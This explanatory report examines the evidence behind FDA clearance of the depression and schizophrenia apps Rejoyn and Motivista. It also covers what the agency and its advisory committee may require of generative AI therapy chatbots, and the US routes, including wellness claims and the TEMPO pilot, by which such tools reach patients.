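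The FDA cleared Motivista for patients aged 18 and over, although only four CONVOKE participants were aged 18 to 21. Rejoyn's indication starts at 22. Click argued that schizophrenia is essentially the same illness at 18 as in older adults, that other treatments work similarly in adolescents, and that clinicians could manage the remaining risks of a "low-risk, non-invasive" product. CONVOKE excluded people who had recently changed their medication or had psychotherapy, and those without stable housing, so it provides little evidence about patients in less settled circumstances, who may find a daily programme hardest to follow.

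### Would anyone notice the difference?

A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter. Researchers often estimate the smallest meaningful change by comparing scores on a detailed scale with a simpler judgement of whether the patient is better. Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026) did this for Rejoyn in *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*. Several of them worked for Otsuka or Click.

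Patients whose clinicians rated them one step better improved by an average of 6.1 points more on the MADRS than patients rated unchanged. When the PHQ-9 was used in place of the clinicians' ratings, the difference was 6.4 points. Rejoyn's average advantage over the sham was 1.78 points, less than a third of either difference. Even the patients whom clinicians rated unchanged improved by an average of 3.0 points on the MADRS.

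This comparison is a little unfair to Rejoyn because six points is a change in one person, while 1.78 is an average across a group. That average could mean that every patient improved by slightly less than two points, or that one in five improved by nine and the rest didn't improve at all. Counting the patients who improved by a meaningful amount is one way to distinguish these cases.

Hudgens and colleagues set the threshold at 8 points using the clinicians' ratings and at 10 points using the PHQ-9. In the main analysis group, 50.3% of Rejoyn users and 44.9% of sham users reached 8 points, while 44.7% and 35.4% reached 10. If those differences are real, about one extra patient reaches 8 points for every 19 treated, and about one extra reaches 10 points for every 11 treated. Both estimates were compatible with no benefit, although the 10-point result became statistically significant when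 the analysis included all randomised patients.

The researchers also argued from the fact that the average Rejoyn user improved by more than 8 points and the average sham user did not. This argument is weak because the unadjusted averages, 9.07 and 7.53, were about a point and a half apart, and the threshold happened to fall between them. The researchers had also derived the thresholds from the same trial after it ended, and they advise caution for that reason.

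Neither Click Therapeutics' summary nor the CONVOKE poster gives the smallest noticeable change on CAINS-MAP, so it is unclear whether patients or their families would notice the 2.6-point difference between groups. Click advertised a "62% relative improvement", which is that difference divided by the control group's 4.2-point improvement. Motivista users' scores fell by about a quarter, not 62%, and the control group's fell by about a sixth.

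Dividing each difference by the spread of patients' scores gives a rough way to compare the two products. Pratap and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.36 for Motivista, and the published figures for Mirai imply about 0.2 for Rejoyn. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If improvements follow a bell curve, the typical Motivista user did better than about 64% of the control group and the typical Rejoyn user did better than about 58%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

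### Is equivalence enough?

Clearing a low-risk add-on with a modest effect is arguably reasonable. Fewer than half of people with depression reach remission on their first antidepressant, and adding a second drug can bring side effects. Rejoyn patients keep their existing treatment and spend a few hours on the course. People with negative symptoms of schizophrenia have even fewer alternatives. The trials of both products also used a more demanding comparison than a waiting list, which was common in the evidence NICE accepted for early use.

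But the argument from low risk has a weakness. Scott, the FDA official who signed both clearance letters, lists three risks for this category: ineffective treatment that lets the condition worsen, software failure that delays access, and incorrect use. Only evidence that the product works can address the first. Also, almost any benefit will outweigh a measured harm close to zero, so a favourable balance of benefit and risk does not show that the benefit is worth having.

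The other objection is that equivalence can let weak evidence for one product support the clearance of the next. reSET was the predicate for Rejoyn, and Rejoyn for Motivista. Once cleared, Rejoyn was as valid a predicate as a product with a successful trial. All three apps deliver behavioural therapy on a phone, but they treat addiction, depression and schizophrenia, with largely different content. The category is so broad that the FDA's database lists Motivista, a schizophrenia treatment, under "Depressive Disorders".

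This did no harm in Motivista's case, because Click did not rely on Rejoyn's results and CONVOKE would have been persuasive without any predicate. The danger is that the maker of the next depression app could point out that a difference of 1.78 points was enough for Rejoyn, much as Lumos Labs defended Prismira's small gain by comparing it with EndeavorRx's. The FDA could still insist on a stronger trial, but the regulation does not require it to.

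Two other products, MamaLift Plus and Daylight, entered the category in the same period. Neither uses AI. Scott's overview gives the conditions they treat but not their controls, endpoints or effects.

| Product | Cleared for | Control, endpoint and effect in the main trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rejoyn | Depression, alongside an antidepressant | Sham app; MADRS at 6 weeks; 1.78 points better, not significant |
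| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia, alongside standard care | Educational app; CAINS-MAP at 16 weeks; 2.6 points better |
| MamaLift Plus | Mild to moderate postpartum depression | Not in Scott's overview |
| Daylight | Generalised anxiety disorder | Not in Scott's overview |

Outside experts had little chance to examine the full trials before the FDA decided. Pharmacy Times' *Digital Therapeutic Shows Promise in Depression Care* cites the Mirai paper, which came out in 2025, the year after the FDA cleared Rejoyn. *JAMA Network Open* published the CONVOKE paper eight weeks after the FDA cleared Motivista.

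The FDA could reduce the problem while keeping the 510(k) route. For example, it could add a special control requiring each new product to meet its primary endpoint against a credible control condition and to report how many patients improved by a meaningful amount. Motivista would have met the first requirement, but Rejoyn would have needed another trial.

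## What the FDA may ask of generative AI therapists

Rejoyn and Motivista give every patient the same prewritten lessons, so a trial of either app tests what later patients will receive. A generative AI therapist generates each reply during the conversation, so no two patients get the same treatment. The company may also replace the underlying model after the trial ends. The FDA has not decided what evidence it will require for such a product.

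The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition when its advisory committee met in November 2025. This still appeared to be true in September 2026, when *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) described Unpacked as the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work on the US market. Unpacked, an AI therapist from Limbic that patients talk to by phone, had reached them through a pilot programme without FDA authorisation.

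The FDA has been planning guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed this guidance in the last of three groups, headed "under construction". The committee's advice and a discussion paper from August 2026 also indicate what the FDA may want from companies, but neither is binding.

### The committee's imaginary chatbot

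Eleven members of the Digital Health Advisory Committee, including three psychiatrists and a psychologist, took part in the meeting. At the start, the chair excluded general-purpose chatbots from the discussion, according to the transcript in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025).

The FDA (2025) asked the members to consider a hypothetical patient and product. An adult with major depression has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose as well as treat, extended it to several conditions, or offered it to children.

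Even the first version of the chatbot would be a standalone therapy, which goes further than the apps the FDA has cleared for depression. The rule the FDA wrote for reSET requires a warning that the software is not a standalone therapy. The chatbot's maker might therefore be unable to use Rejoyn as a predicate and have to make a De Novo request.

The members' demands, which the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records, grew with each step.

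| Version of the chatbot | What members wanted to see |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | A stronger comparison than a waiting list; few exclusions; measures of daily functioning as well as the PHQ-9; the rate of missed safety events; early testing under clinicians' oversight |
| Sold without prescription to adults with diagnosed depression | Mild cases only; evidence as strong as for supervised use; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
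| Diagnoses and treats depression on its own | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; validated ways to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when unsure |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions on its own | All of this to a very high standard; several layers of assessment; validated biomarkers; long-term research |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 and under | Large controlled trials in young people; specialists in child mental health; continuous clinical oversight; strict limits on use |

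The demand for a better comparison matches the FDA's usual preference for blinded trials with a sham or active control. Law360 reported that Pamela Scott, who signed the Rejoyn and Motivista clearance letters, told the committee that the agency was open to advice on how to blind a chatbot trial.

Designing a sham chatbot for these trials will be difficult. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA wanted users to spend as much time on the sham as on the real product and to find it just as easy to use. A company could build a friendly chatbot that knows no CBT, but friendly conversation may itself relieve depression, and the trial might then find little difference between two helpful products. If the sham gave dull, evasive replies, participants would soon guess which chatbot they had. Comparing the product with human therapists would avoid the need for a sham, but it would measure something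 different, and the patient in the scenario has refused to see a therapist.

Members also wanted to know how often a chatbot misses a safety event, such as a patient disclosing a plan for suicide. An ordinary trial would struggle to measure this because such events are rare. If a chatbot responds correctly to every crisis in a study, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

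3 ÷ number of crises observed

To show that its chatbot misses fewer than 1% of crises, a company would need about 300 crises without a single miss. In Rejoyn's main trial, 15 of 386 patients had clinically important suicidal thoughts or behaviour during treatment. If the same share of the chatbot's users had a crisis, and each of them had only one, the company would need about 7,700 users, or about 20 times as many patients as in Rejoyn's trial. Much of the evidence would therefore probably have to come from simulated conversations or from monitoring after sale.

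### Without a prescription, without a clinician

The panel members considered every nonprescription version much riskier than the prescribed one. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that they were also hesitant about the prescribed version for higher-risk patients without a clinician overseeing its use.

If a chatbot makes its own diagnoses, its errors affect all the care that follows. Suppose 1,000 people who feel low try one. Two hundred of them have major depression, and the chatbot correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It would detect depression in 180 people and miss it in 20. It would also diagnose depression in 80 people who don't have it, so nearly a third of its 260 depression diagnoses would be wrong. Some of those 80 people might have bipolar disorder or a thyroid problem, which need different treatment.

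Such errors also complicate the trial. In its briefing, the FDA asked how a single study could safely test diagnosis and treatment together. If researchers enrolled all 260 people, some participants would not have depression, and some of those would soon have felt better anyway. An independent clinical interview with each participant would show who did not have depression, but the product's future users would not get that interview.

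For a chatbot covering several conditions, members wanted validated biomarkers, meaning physical signs that indicate an illness. This demand may be impossible to meet at present. Rebecca Haigler of the consultancy Healthsperien told the same meeting that mental health has no clear biomarkers. Kintsugi, a company that screens for depression by analysing people's voices, was preparing a De Novo request at the time.

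The members were strongly uncomfortable with any use by children and adolescents without a prescription or a clinician. They mentioned developing brains and the known harms of excessive screen use, and feared a two-tier system in which poorly served young people get chatbots while others get therapists.

### Who should wait for the evidence?

Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth researcher behind the AI therapist Therabot, argued against rules so rigid that they keep good products from patients. He told the committee that people already use general-purpose chatbots for therapy, without the protections a purpose-built system could offer. He wanted the FDA to support systems with expert-reviewed training data, crisis procedures and human oversight. He warned against limiting them to prescription use or to a single diagnosis, since many patients have more than one condition. He said developers should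 test their own models continuously and the FDA should audit their testing.

Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI wanted less regulation for a different kind of product. His company sells Ash, an app that offers support with stress and relationships, as a wellness product. Hull argued that existing FDA policy deals with the main risks of such apps. When a committee member asked how users would know what Ash is for, he pointed to repeated notices that it cannot diagnose and that people should use it alongside professional care.

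Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted rigorous trials before any AI therapy tool goes on sale. He argued that the FDA had cleared earlier digital devices on limited evidence and tends to approve products first and look for problems later. He said that companies should have to show before sale how their model's behaviour might drift, and that no child should use an autonomous AI therapist until it has proved safe and effective in adults. He also worried that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against claims by injured patients.

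Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, considered the 510(k) route inappropriate for these products and wanted randomised trials under De Novo or premarket approval. She also rejected the distinction between wellness apps and devices, because someone with mild symptoms can quickly reach a crisis while using the same app. She thought warnings would not solve this, because people who avoid therapy are unlikely to follow advice to seek it.

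Much of this disagreement depends on what patients would do without an authorised product. Jacobson's argument is strong for people who would otherwise confide in a general-purpose chatbot, but weaker for those who would have seen a therapist and choose an authorised one instead because of the FDA's decision. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that AI tools can draw people away from proven treatments. A trial in patients who have already turned down therapy would provide little evidence about people who would otherwise have seen a therapist, and the two groups are hard to keep apart once a product is on sale.

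Rejoyn's history also lends some support to Abrams's complaint. The FDA cleared the app for depression after its main trial missed the primary endpoint, and Rejoyn's lessons, unlike a generative AI therapist's responses, are the same for every patient.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Jacobson told the committee that Therabot had produced strong improvements in a randomised trial. At the same meeting, Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Both could say this because of how the trial was designed.

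Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. Experts then wrote new training material based on CBT, and the team used it to build Therabot. The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

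| Average fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Therabot's effect size for depression was between 0.8 and 0.9, which is large by the usual convention and about four times Rejoyn's. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. People used it for more than six hours on average, whereas most users of mental health apps soon abandon them.

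Rejoyn was tested against a sham app, however, while Therabot was tested only against a waiting list. In Rejoyn's trial, patients using the sham app improved by 5.10 points on the PHQ-9 in six weeks, nearly twice as much as Therabot's waitlist group did in four. If Therabot's control group had also improved by 5.10 points, Therabot's advantage at four weeks would have been about one point instead of three and a half. The comparison is rough, because Rejoyn's patients were all taking antidepressants and had two more weeks to improve, but it shows why the committee did not want to rely on waiting lists.

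Jacobson explained that his team also monitored every message in near real time during the trial. A classifier screened messages for signs of a crisis and offered users ways to get help, while staff assessed risk and intervened when necessary. This was the responsible way to run a first trial, and it fits the committee's advice to begin with clinicians' oversight. But it means the researchers tested Therabot together with a team of people, while the patient in the FDA's scenario would be at home alone with the chatbot. The trial can't show how many crises the software would have missed without human monitoring.

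### Limbic's test against human therapists

A trial by Limbic's researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, used a much more demanding comparison. As Giese describes it, the trial randomly assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to a single unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same model inside Limbic's "cognitive layer". The layer screens each message for risk, chooses a CBT technique, writes detailed instructions for the model and checks its reply.

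Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which trainers use to assess human therapists. The models with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and also outscored the human therapists. About three-quarters of the sessions with the layer exceeded a score that only the top tenth of human sessions reached.

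This is impressive, but nobody measured whether the participants' symptoms improved. They were volunteers who each had one conversation, and none reported being at risk of harming themselves.

| | Therabot (2025) | Limbic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Waiting list | Human therapists and general-purpose models |
| Main outcome | Patients' symptoms | Clinicians' ratings of the session |
| Length | Four weeks, with follow-up at eight | One session |
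| Participants | Adults with clinical symptoms or at high risk | Volunteers with well-being concerns |

The committee wanted both the outcome measured in Therabot's trial and the comparison made in Limbic's. A company could include both in one trial by randomly assigning patients with depression to a course with its chatbot or to an established treatment, then measuring symptoms and daily functioning.

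Limbic has also published test results for individual parts of its software. Its model for detecting suicidal thoughts and risks to others had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of risky messages the model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. A model scores 0.69 if both shares are 69%, but also if it catches 95% of risky messages and only 54% of its alarms are justified. A model with this score could therefore miss 31% of risky messages or only 5%, so the F1 score alone is not enough to answer the committee's question about missed safety events.

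### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA would judge the risk of each function on two axes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, explains how the axes work.

The first axis is how independently the software acts. The least independent software gives information without steering the user, such as a score for heart disease risk. Software at the next level gives information that pushes the user towards an action, such as going to hospital. Software at the third level acts under a clinician's supervision, and software at the highest level acts alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that prescribes antibiotics for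 a confirmed throat infection and software that starts emergency treatment for a stroke both act alone, but an error in the stroke software could do far more damage.

A company could not lower a chatbot's risk rating by adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" if the chatbot was still directing the patient. The FDA would also consider how a long conversation might realistically develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Products for patients might receive a higher risk rating than products for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

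The proposed evaluation takes its inspiration from how physicians are trained and assessed, the FDA explained when it announced the paper. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and nobody can test a chatbot on every sentence a patient might type. The FDA would start with benchmarking, in which developers run the finished product through large numbers of tests outside clinical care. There are ten areas:

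- three on safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, and admitting uncertainty;
- four on clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication;
- two on consistency: giving reliable answers when the wording changes, and performing equally well for different groups of people;
- one on software that plans and carries out tasks.

The next step is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods, from least to most rigorous: running the product on old patient data, running it silently alongside real care, testing it with trained actors, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial. Some products might not need a prospective study.

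Once the product is on the market, the company would repeat the benchmarks, ask independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more of this monitoring.

### A depression chatbot under the proposed scheme

The prescribed chatbot in the committee's first scenario would probably fall in the highest-risk corner of the chart. It delivers treatment at home with no clinician present, which puts it at or near the top of the first axis. On the second axis, a useless breathing exercise does little harm, but a missed suicidal crisis could be fatal.

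Its maker could lower the risk. Giese places Unpacked in the supervised band, with limited consequences, because clinicians supervise every patient and Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder. But the committee wanted few exclusions, so that trials would resemble real use. Suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, and some patients who don't have them at the start will develop them during treatment. Excluding patients makes a product safer to launch but leaves less evidence about the people for whom a mistake would be most serious.

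For benchmarking, the company might simulate a patient who first complains of poor sleep and gradually becomes more hopeless. Testers would record how long the chatbot takes to escalate and whether it offers false reassurance first. The FDA would also count needless escalation as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by sending every sad user to an emergency department. The company could run thousands of simulated crises at little cost, whereas a trial's limited sample size makes missed events hard to measure. However, suicidal thoughts may be easier to detect in simulated patients than in real ones, who often hint at them or deny them.

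Two of the five methods of clinical confirmation are of little use here. Giese points out that a company cannot replay an old therapy conversation through a new chatbot, because a different reply would have changed what the patient said next. A chatbot running silently in the background can't take part in a conversation. The three remaining methods are actors, clinicians' judgements and a prospective study. Limbic's trial combined all three to some extent, with volunteers in place of actors.

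It is unclear whether the company would have to show that patients' depression improves. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a "median clinician in practice". It acknowledges that such studies may be too small to test conventional measures of effectiveness. A chatbot could pass such a comparison by conducting good sessions, even if good sessions don't predict recovery. The committee had asked for measures of symptoms and functioning and a credible control group, but the proposed scheme doesn't guarantee any of these.

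Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify how much testing each part of the chart would require, or how the chart relates to the three existing device classes. It interprets the FDA's paper as keeping the ordinary standard of safety and effectiveness. If that is right, a chatbot in the highest-risk corner of the chart should need a prospective study with patient outcomes, but the FDA has not committed to requiring one.

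### Could monitoring replace a trial?

Innolitics strongly favours shifting the burden of proof from trials before sale to monitoring afterwards. The firm argues that a trial before sale tests one version of a model on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring covers every later version and catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would benefit from the change, but its point that models change after a trial is sound.

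Limbic's research shows how this could work. Its researchers used a language model to rate 19,674 real conversations from 8,920 users, after checking that model's ratings against those of the clinicians in the trial. Clinicians also scored 128 of the real transcripts. In the trial, the researchers had also tested four language models, which varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside Limbic's layer. Results like these give a company some reason to believe that replacing the model will not ruin the therapy.

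The device maker might not know when the model changes, because another firm usually runs it. The FDA has suggested that model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their training data, known failures and updates. Device makers could then cite these filings. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to take part.

Monitoring is much better at detecting unsafe replies than at showing that a treatment works. If users' PHQ-9 scores fall after launch, the FDA can't tell whether the chatbot caused the fall without a control group, even if scores come from 100,000 users instead of 1,000. The FDA is considering accepting monitoring in place of some trial evidence. This is more reasonable for rare safety failures, which most trials are too small to find, than for effectiveness, which a randomised trial of a few hundred patients can establish.

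### The responses

The public had until 19 October 2026 to comment on the paper. It received more than 500 comments, with competing views on the best approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two axes but argued that the chart should guide how much evidence a company collects without becoming a new de facto classification system. The Chamber feared that small differences in how a company describes its product could greatly change the requirements, and it asked for worked examples from several fields of medicine.

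It also objected to treating products as riskier simply because patients use them. It argued that risk should depend on how the output leads to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. This is a fair point about an app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment. It would not justify treating the depression chatbot as less risky, because nobody reviews the chatbot's replies before the patient sees them.

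The Chamber also disliked the word "competency" because it could imply that software has general, human-like ability. It proposed testing specific tasks instead, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate. Those tasks are already among the FDA's ten areas, so the two approaches may not differ much in practice. The wording could still matter in advertising, where a company might present a good benchmark result as proof that its chatbot is as good as a therapist.

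Healthcare providers were more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their devices because those companies are best placed to evaluate them. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, had raised a similar concern with the advisory committee, telling it that the organisations deploying AI usually bear the liability at present, rather than the developers.

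After the committee meeting, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) at the institute Data & Society raised a more basic problem in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. They argued that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use". The FDA's system starts from what a maker intends its product to do, but in an open-ended conversation the patient strongly influences how the product is used. Patients may use a chatbot authorised for mild depression to discuss a divorce, a drinking problem or whether to stop taking medication.

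None of this is policy yet. The FDA states on its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing new requirements. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later, and it set policy through individual decisions in the meantime. Policy on generative AI therapists could develop the same way, with the first successful De Novo request setting the special controls for later products, as reSET's did in 2017.

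## US routes to patients before the FDA has reviewed effectiveness

The FDA has not settled what evidence a generative AI therapist needs, but Americans can already use one. Some companies sell chatbots as wellness products, which need no review. Other software is legally a medical device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for such devices. Since the summer of 2026, a few companies have been able to treat patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, provided they collect evidence while doing so.

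### Stress, but not an anxiety disorder

Under its general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA does not review a product that poses little risk and whose maker makes only wellness claims. These include claims about relaxation and stress management, but not about treating an anxiety disorder. The revision mostly loosened the policy for wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, and it did not change the distinction between wellness and treatment claims.

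The FDA's slides for its November 2025 committee meeting contrast an app that gives stress tips with one for people who have an anxiety diagnosis. An app that claims to treat the disorder itself must meet the full requirements.

| What the maker says the app does | Status | Evidence the FDA requires before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Gives tips for managing stress | Not a device | None |
| Offers a "skill of the day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety | Device, under enforcement discretion | None |
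| Treats generalised anxiety disorder | Regulated device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

The same breathing exercise could appear in all three apps, so a company that wants to avoid the cost of a trial can change its advertising without changing the software.

Slingshot AI offers its generative AI chatbot, Ash, as a wellness product. Ash's repeated notices that it cannot diagnose help keep its official purpose within the wellness category, but they have less influence on who uses it. People with major depression can describe their symptoms to Ash as easily as to a chatbot that claims to treat depression, and the FDA has not required evidence that using Ash will help them.

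The FDA can consider a company's advertisements and other statements when it decides what a product is for, so a disclaimer in the app would not cancel out a promise made elsewhere to treat depression. The low-risk condition may also be hard for an open-ended chatbot to meet because, unlike a breathing timer, it can give a suicidal user bad advice.

Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) supports the light regulation because it leaves companies free to develop cheap services. The article notes that within days of the new guidance, OpenAI opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their health data. Low prices matter to people who can't afford a therapist, but they aren't evidence that a chatbot relieves depression.

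A wellness app can also be the first step towards a medical product. Giese recommends that developers start with low-risk uses, perhaps a general wellness device, and expand once they have real-world evidence. Limbic did something similar. Of the 8,920 users whose conversations its researchers analysed, 8,435 used its North American app for well-being support. Their conversations helped show how the software behaves at scale, but they provide little evidence of how well it treats people with clinical depression.

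### Devices the FDA leaves alone

The FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for the "skill of the day" app because the risk is low. A poor suggestion wastes a few minutes at worst, as long as the patient doesn't rely on the app in place of treatment. The FDA could start enforcing those requirements without a new law, so this route is less secure than falling outside the definition of a device.

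In April 2020, as clinics closed because of COVID-19, the FDA extended enforcement discretion to digital treatments for psychiatric disorders so that patients could get help at home. For the length of the public health emergency, it let companies sell these products without the 510(k) clearance normally required and without showing that they worked, as long as the products did not create an undue risk.

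The emergency ended in May 2023, and the FDA gave companies 180 days to adjust. Companies that wanted to keep selling a product as a treatment had to apply for authorisation by 7 November 2023, and could keep selling it while the FDA reviewed the application. The others had to stop selling their products as treatments.

Akili launched EndeavorOTC under this policy about a year before the FDA cleared it. Big Health also offered Sleepio and Daylight under the policy before obtaining clearance. These products stayed on the market through the transition. But the FDA did not ask companies using the policy to collect outcome data from their customers, so it learned much less than it could have from three years of patient use.

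### How a company gets into TEMPO

TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) is meant to avoid that mistake. The FDA announced it in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a new payment model in Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Selected companies can supply a device to ACCESS patients before the FDA has authorised it, but they must collect data on the results, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later.

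FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits participation to US-based companies whose devices are close to ready for use. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not present a potential for serious risk. It must also be for one of four groups of conditions, one of which is depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each group and has set no limit on the number of patients.

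A company first sends a statement of interest that describes the device's purpose and lists the requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce. Evidence of safety is optional at this stage. The FDA then follows up with some of the applicants. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the notice that created the pilot, lists seven kinds of information that may help:

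- a description of the device and the claims the company wants to make;
- data on safety and function, and support for a reasonable expectation of benefit;
- details of the company's quality management system;
- a plan to reduce risks and to collect, monitor and report real-world data;
- performance goals and a statistical plan for patient outcomes;
- a timeline for collecting data and applying for authorisation;
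- a schedule of interim reports, for instance every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

The main concession is in the second item, under which a company needs only a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit" rather than a reasonable assurance of effectiveness. It can support this with published papers and a summary of unpublished data. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence is enough. The law firm also warns companies that the FDA can narrow or withdraw its discretion.

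The FDA may also waive its rules on informed consent and review by an ethics board, which normally apply when a company tests an unauthorised device on patients. Patients still have some protection because ACCESS requires enhanced consent when their care involves a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. But a consent form doesn't replace review by an ethics board, which also assesses whether a study is sound enough to justify its risks.

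A company in the pilot can hold "sprint" discussions with the FDA to try to agree on a specific point within, for example, 45 days. The company may not use its place in TEMPO to sell the device outside ACCESS. Selection does not guarantee later authorisation, and the FDA may ask for more data than the pilot produces.

Morgan Lewis points out in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) that companies gain little from the TEMPO pilot if the FDA has already authorised their devices for the same purpose. This may seem unfair to Otsuka, which had to run a sham-controlled trial of Rejoyn before it could sell the app. A competitor in TEMPO can start treating Medicare patients with depression with less evidence.

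### What ACCESS pays for

ACCESS began in July 2026. Alston & Bird (2026) reported that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, would accept applications until April 2033. Healthcare organisations that join receive recurring payments for managing a patient's condition. These payments depend on measurable improvements in health, whereas Medicare usually pays for each service regardless of the result.

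CMS monitors the organisations' performance and can remove those that don't meet its standards for quality, safety or outcomes. It will also publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. This gives companies a stronger incentive to improve outcomes than the wellness route does.

Paying for outcomes still doesn't show that the device caused them. Under a hypothetical rule, CMS might count a fall of at least five points on the PHQ-9 as success. In the Therabot trial, the average score fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks with the chatbot and by 4.22 on the waiting list. If individual changes in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, about 72% of the chatbot group would reach the target, but so would about 44% of the waiting list. About 44 of every 72 successes CMS paid for would therefore have happened without the chatbot.

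The evidence the FDA will receive has the same problem. The agency's notice asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not mention a control group. A company could reach its goal with a five-point average fall in PHQ-9 scores, about the same as the fall among people who used the sham app in Rejoyn's trial. The company would need a comparison group to find out whether its device works. If more patients want the service than its clinicians can supervise, the company could invite them in random order and compare those who have started with those still waiting.

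### The first four companies

Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, became the first participant in the FDA's digital device pilot on 22 July 2026. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Two of the four offer mental health products.

| Company | Device | Purpose | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
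| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Helps screen for diabetes and improve blood sugar control | Yes, according to Giese |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication | Yes, according to Becker's |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers CBT by phone for depression or anxiety | Yes |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports therapy or medication for moderate depression or anxiety | Not described as using it |

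Unpacked is the only generative AI therapist in the group. Patients have scheduled 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice agent and can also check in with it at any hour. They need only a landline, which helps older people without a smartphone. Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic review patients' progress and what they discuss in sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over the treatment.

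Limbic's exclusions include people over 80 with signs of frailty. SonderMind's app is for adults aged 22 and over. MedTech Dive reported that it is not suitable for people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or PTSD.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that the company submitted more than 100 pages of documents to get into TEMPO, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. It is not public which of them persuaded the FDA. Limbic's trial against human therapists, the closest published test of the technology behind Unpacked, did not measure symptoms. Limbic has still published more than the other three companies, none of which has released much about its study designs, according to Giese.

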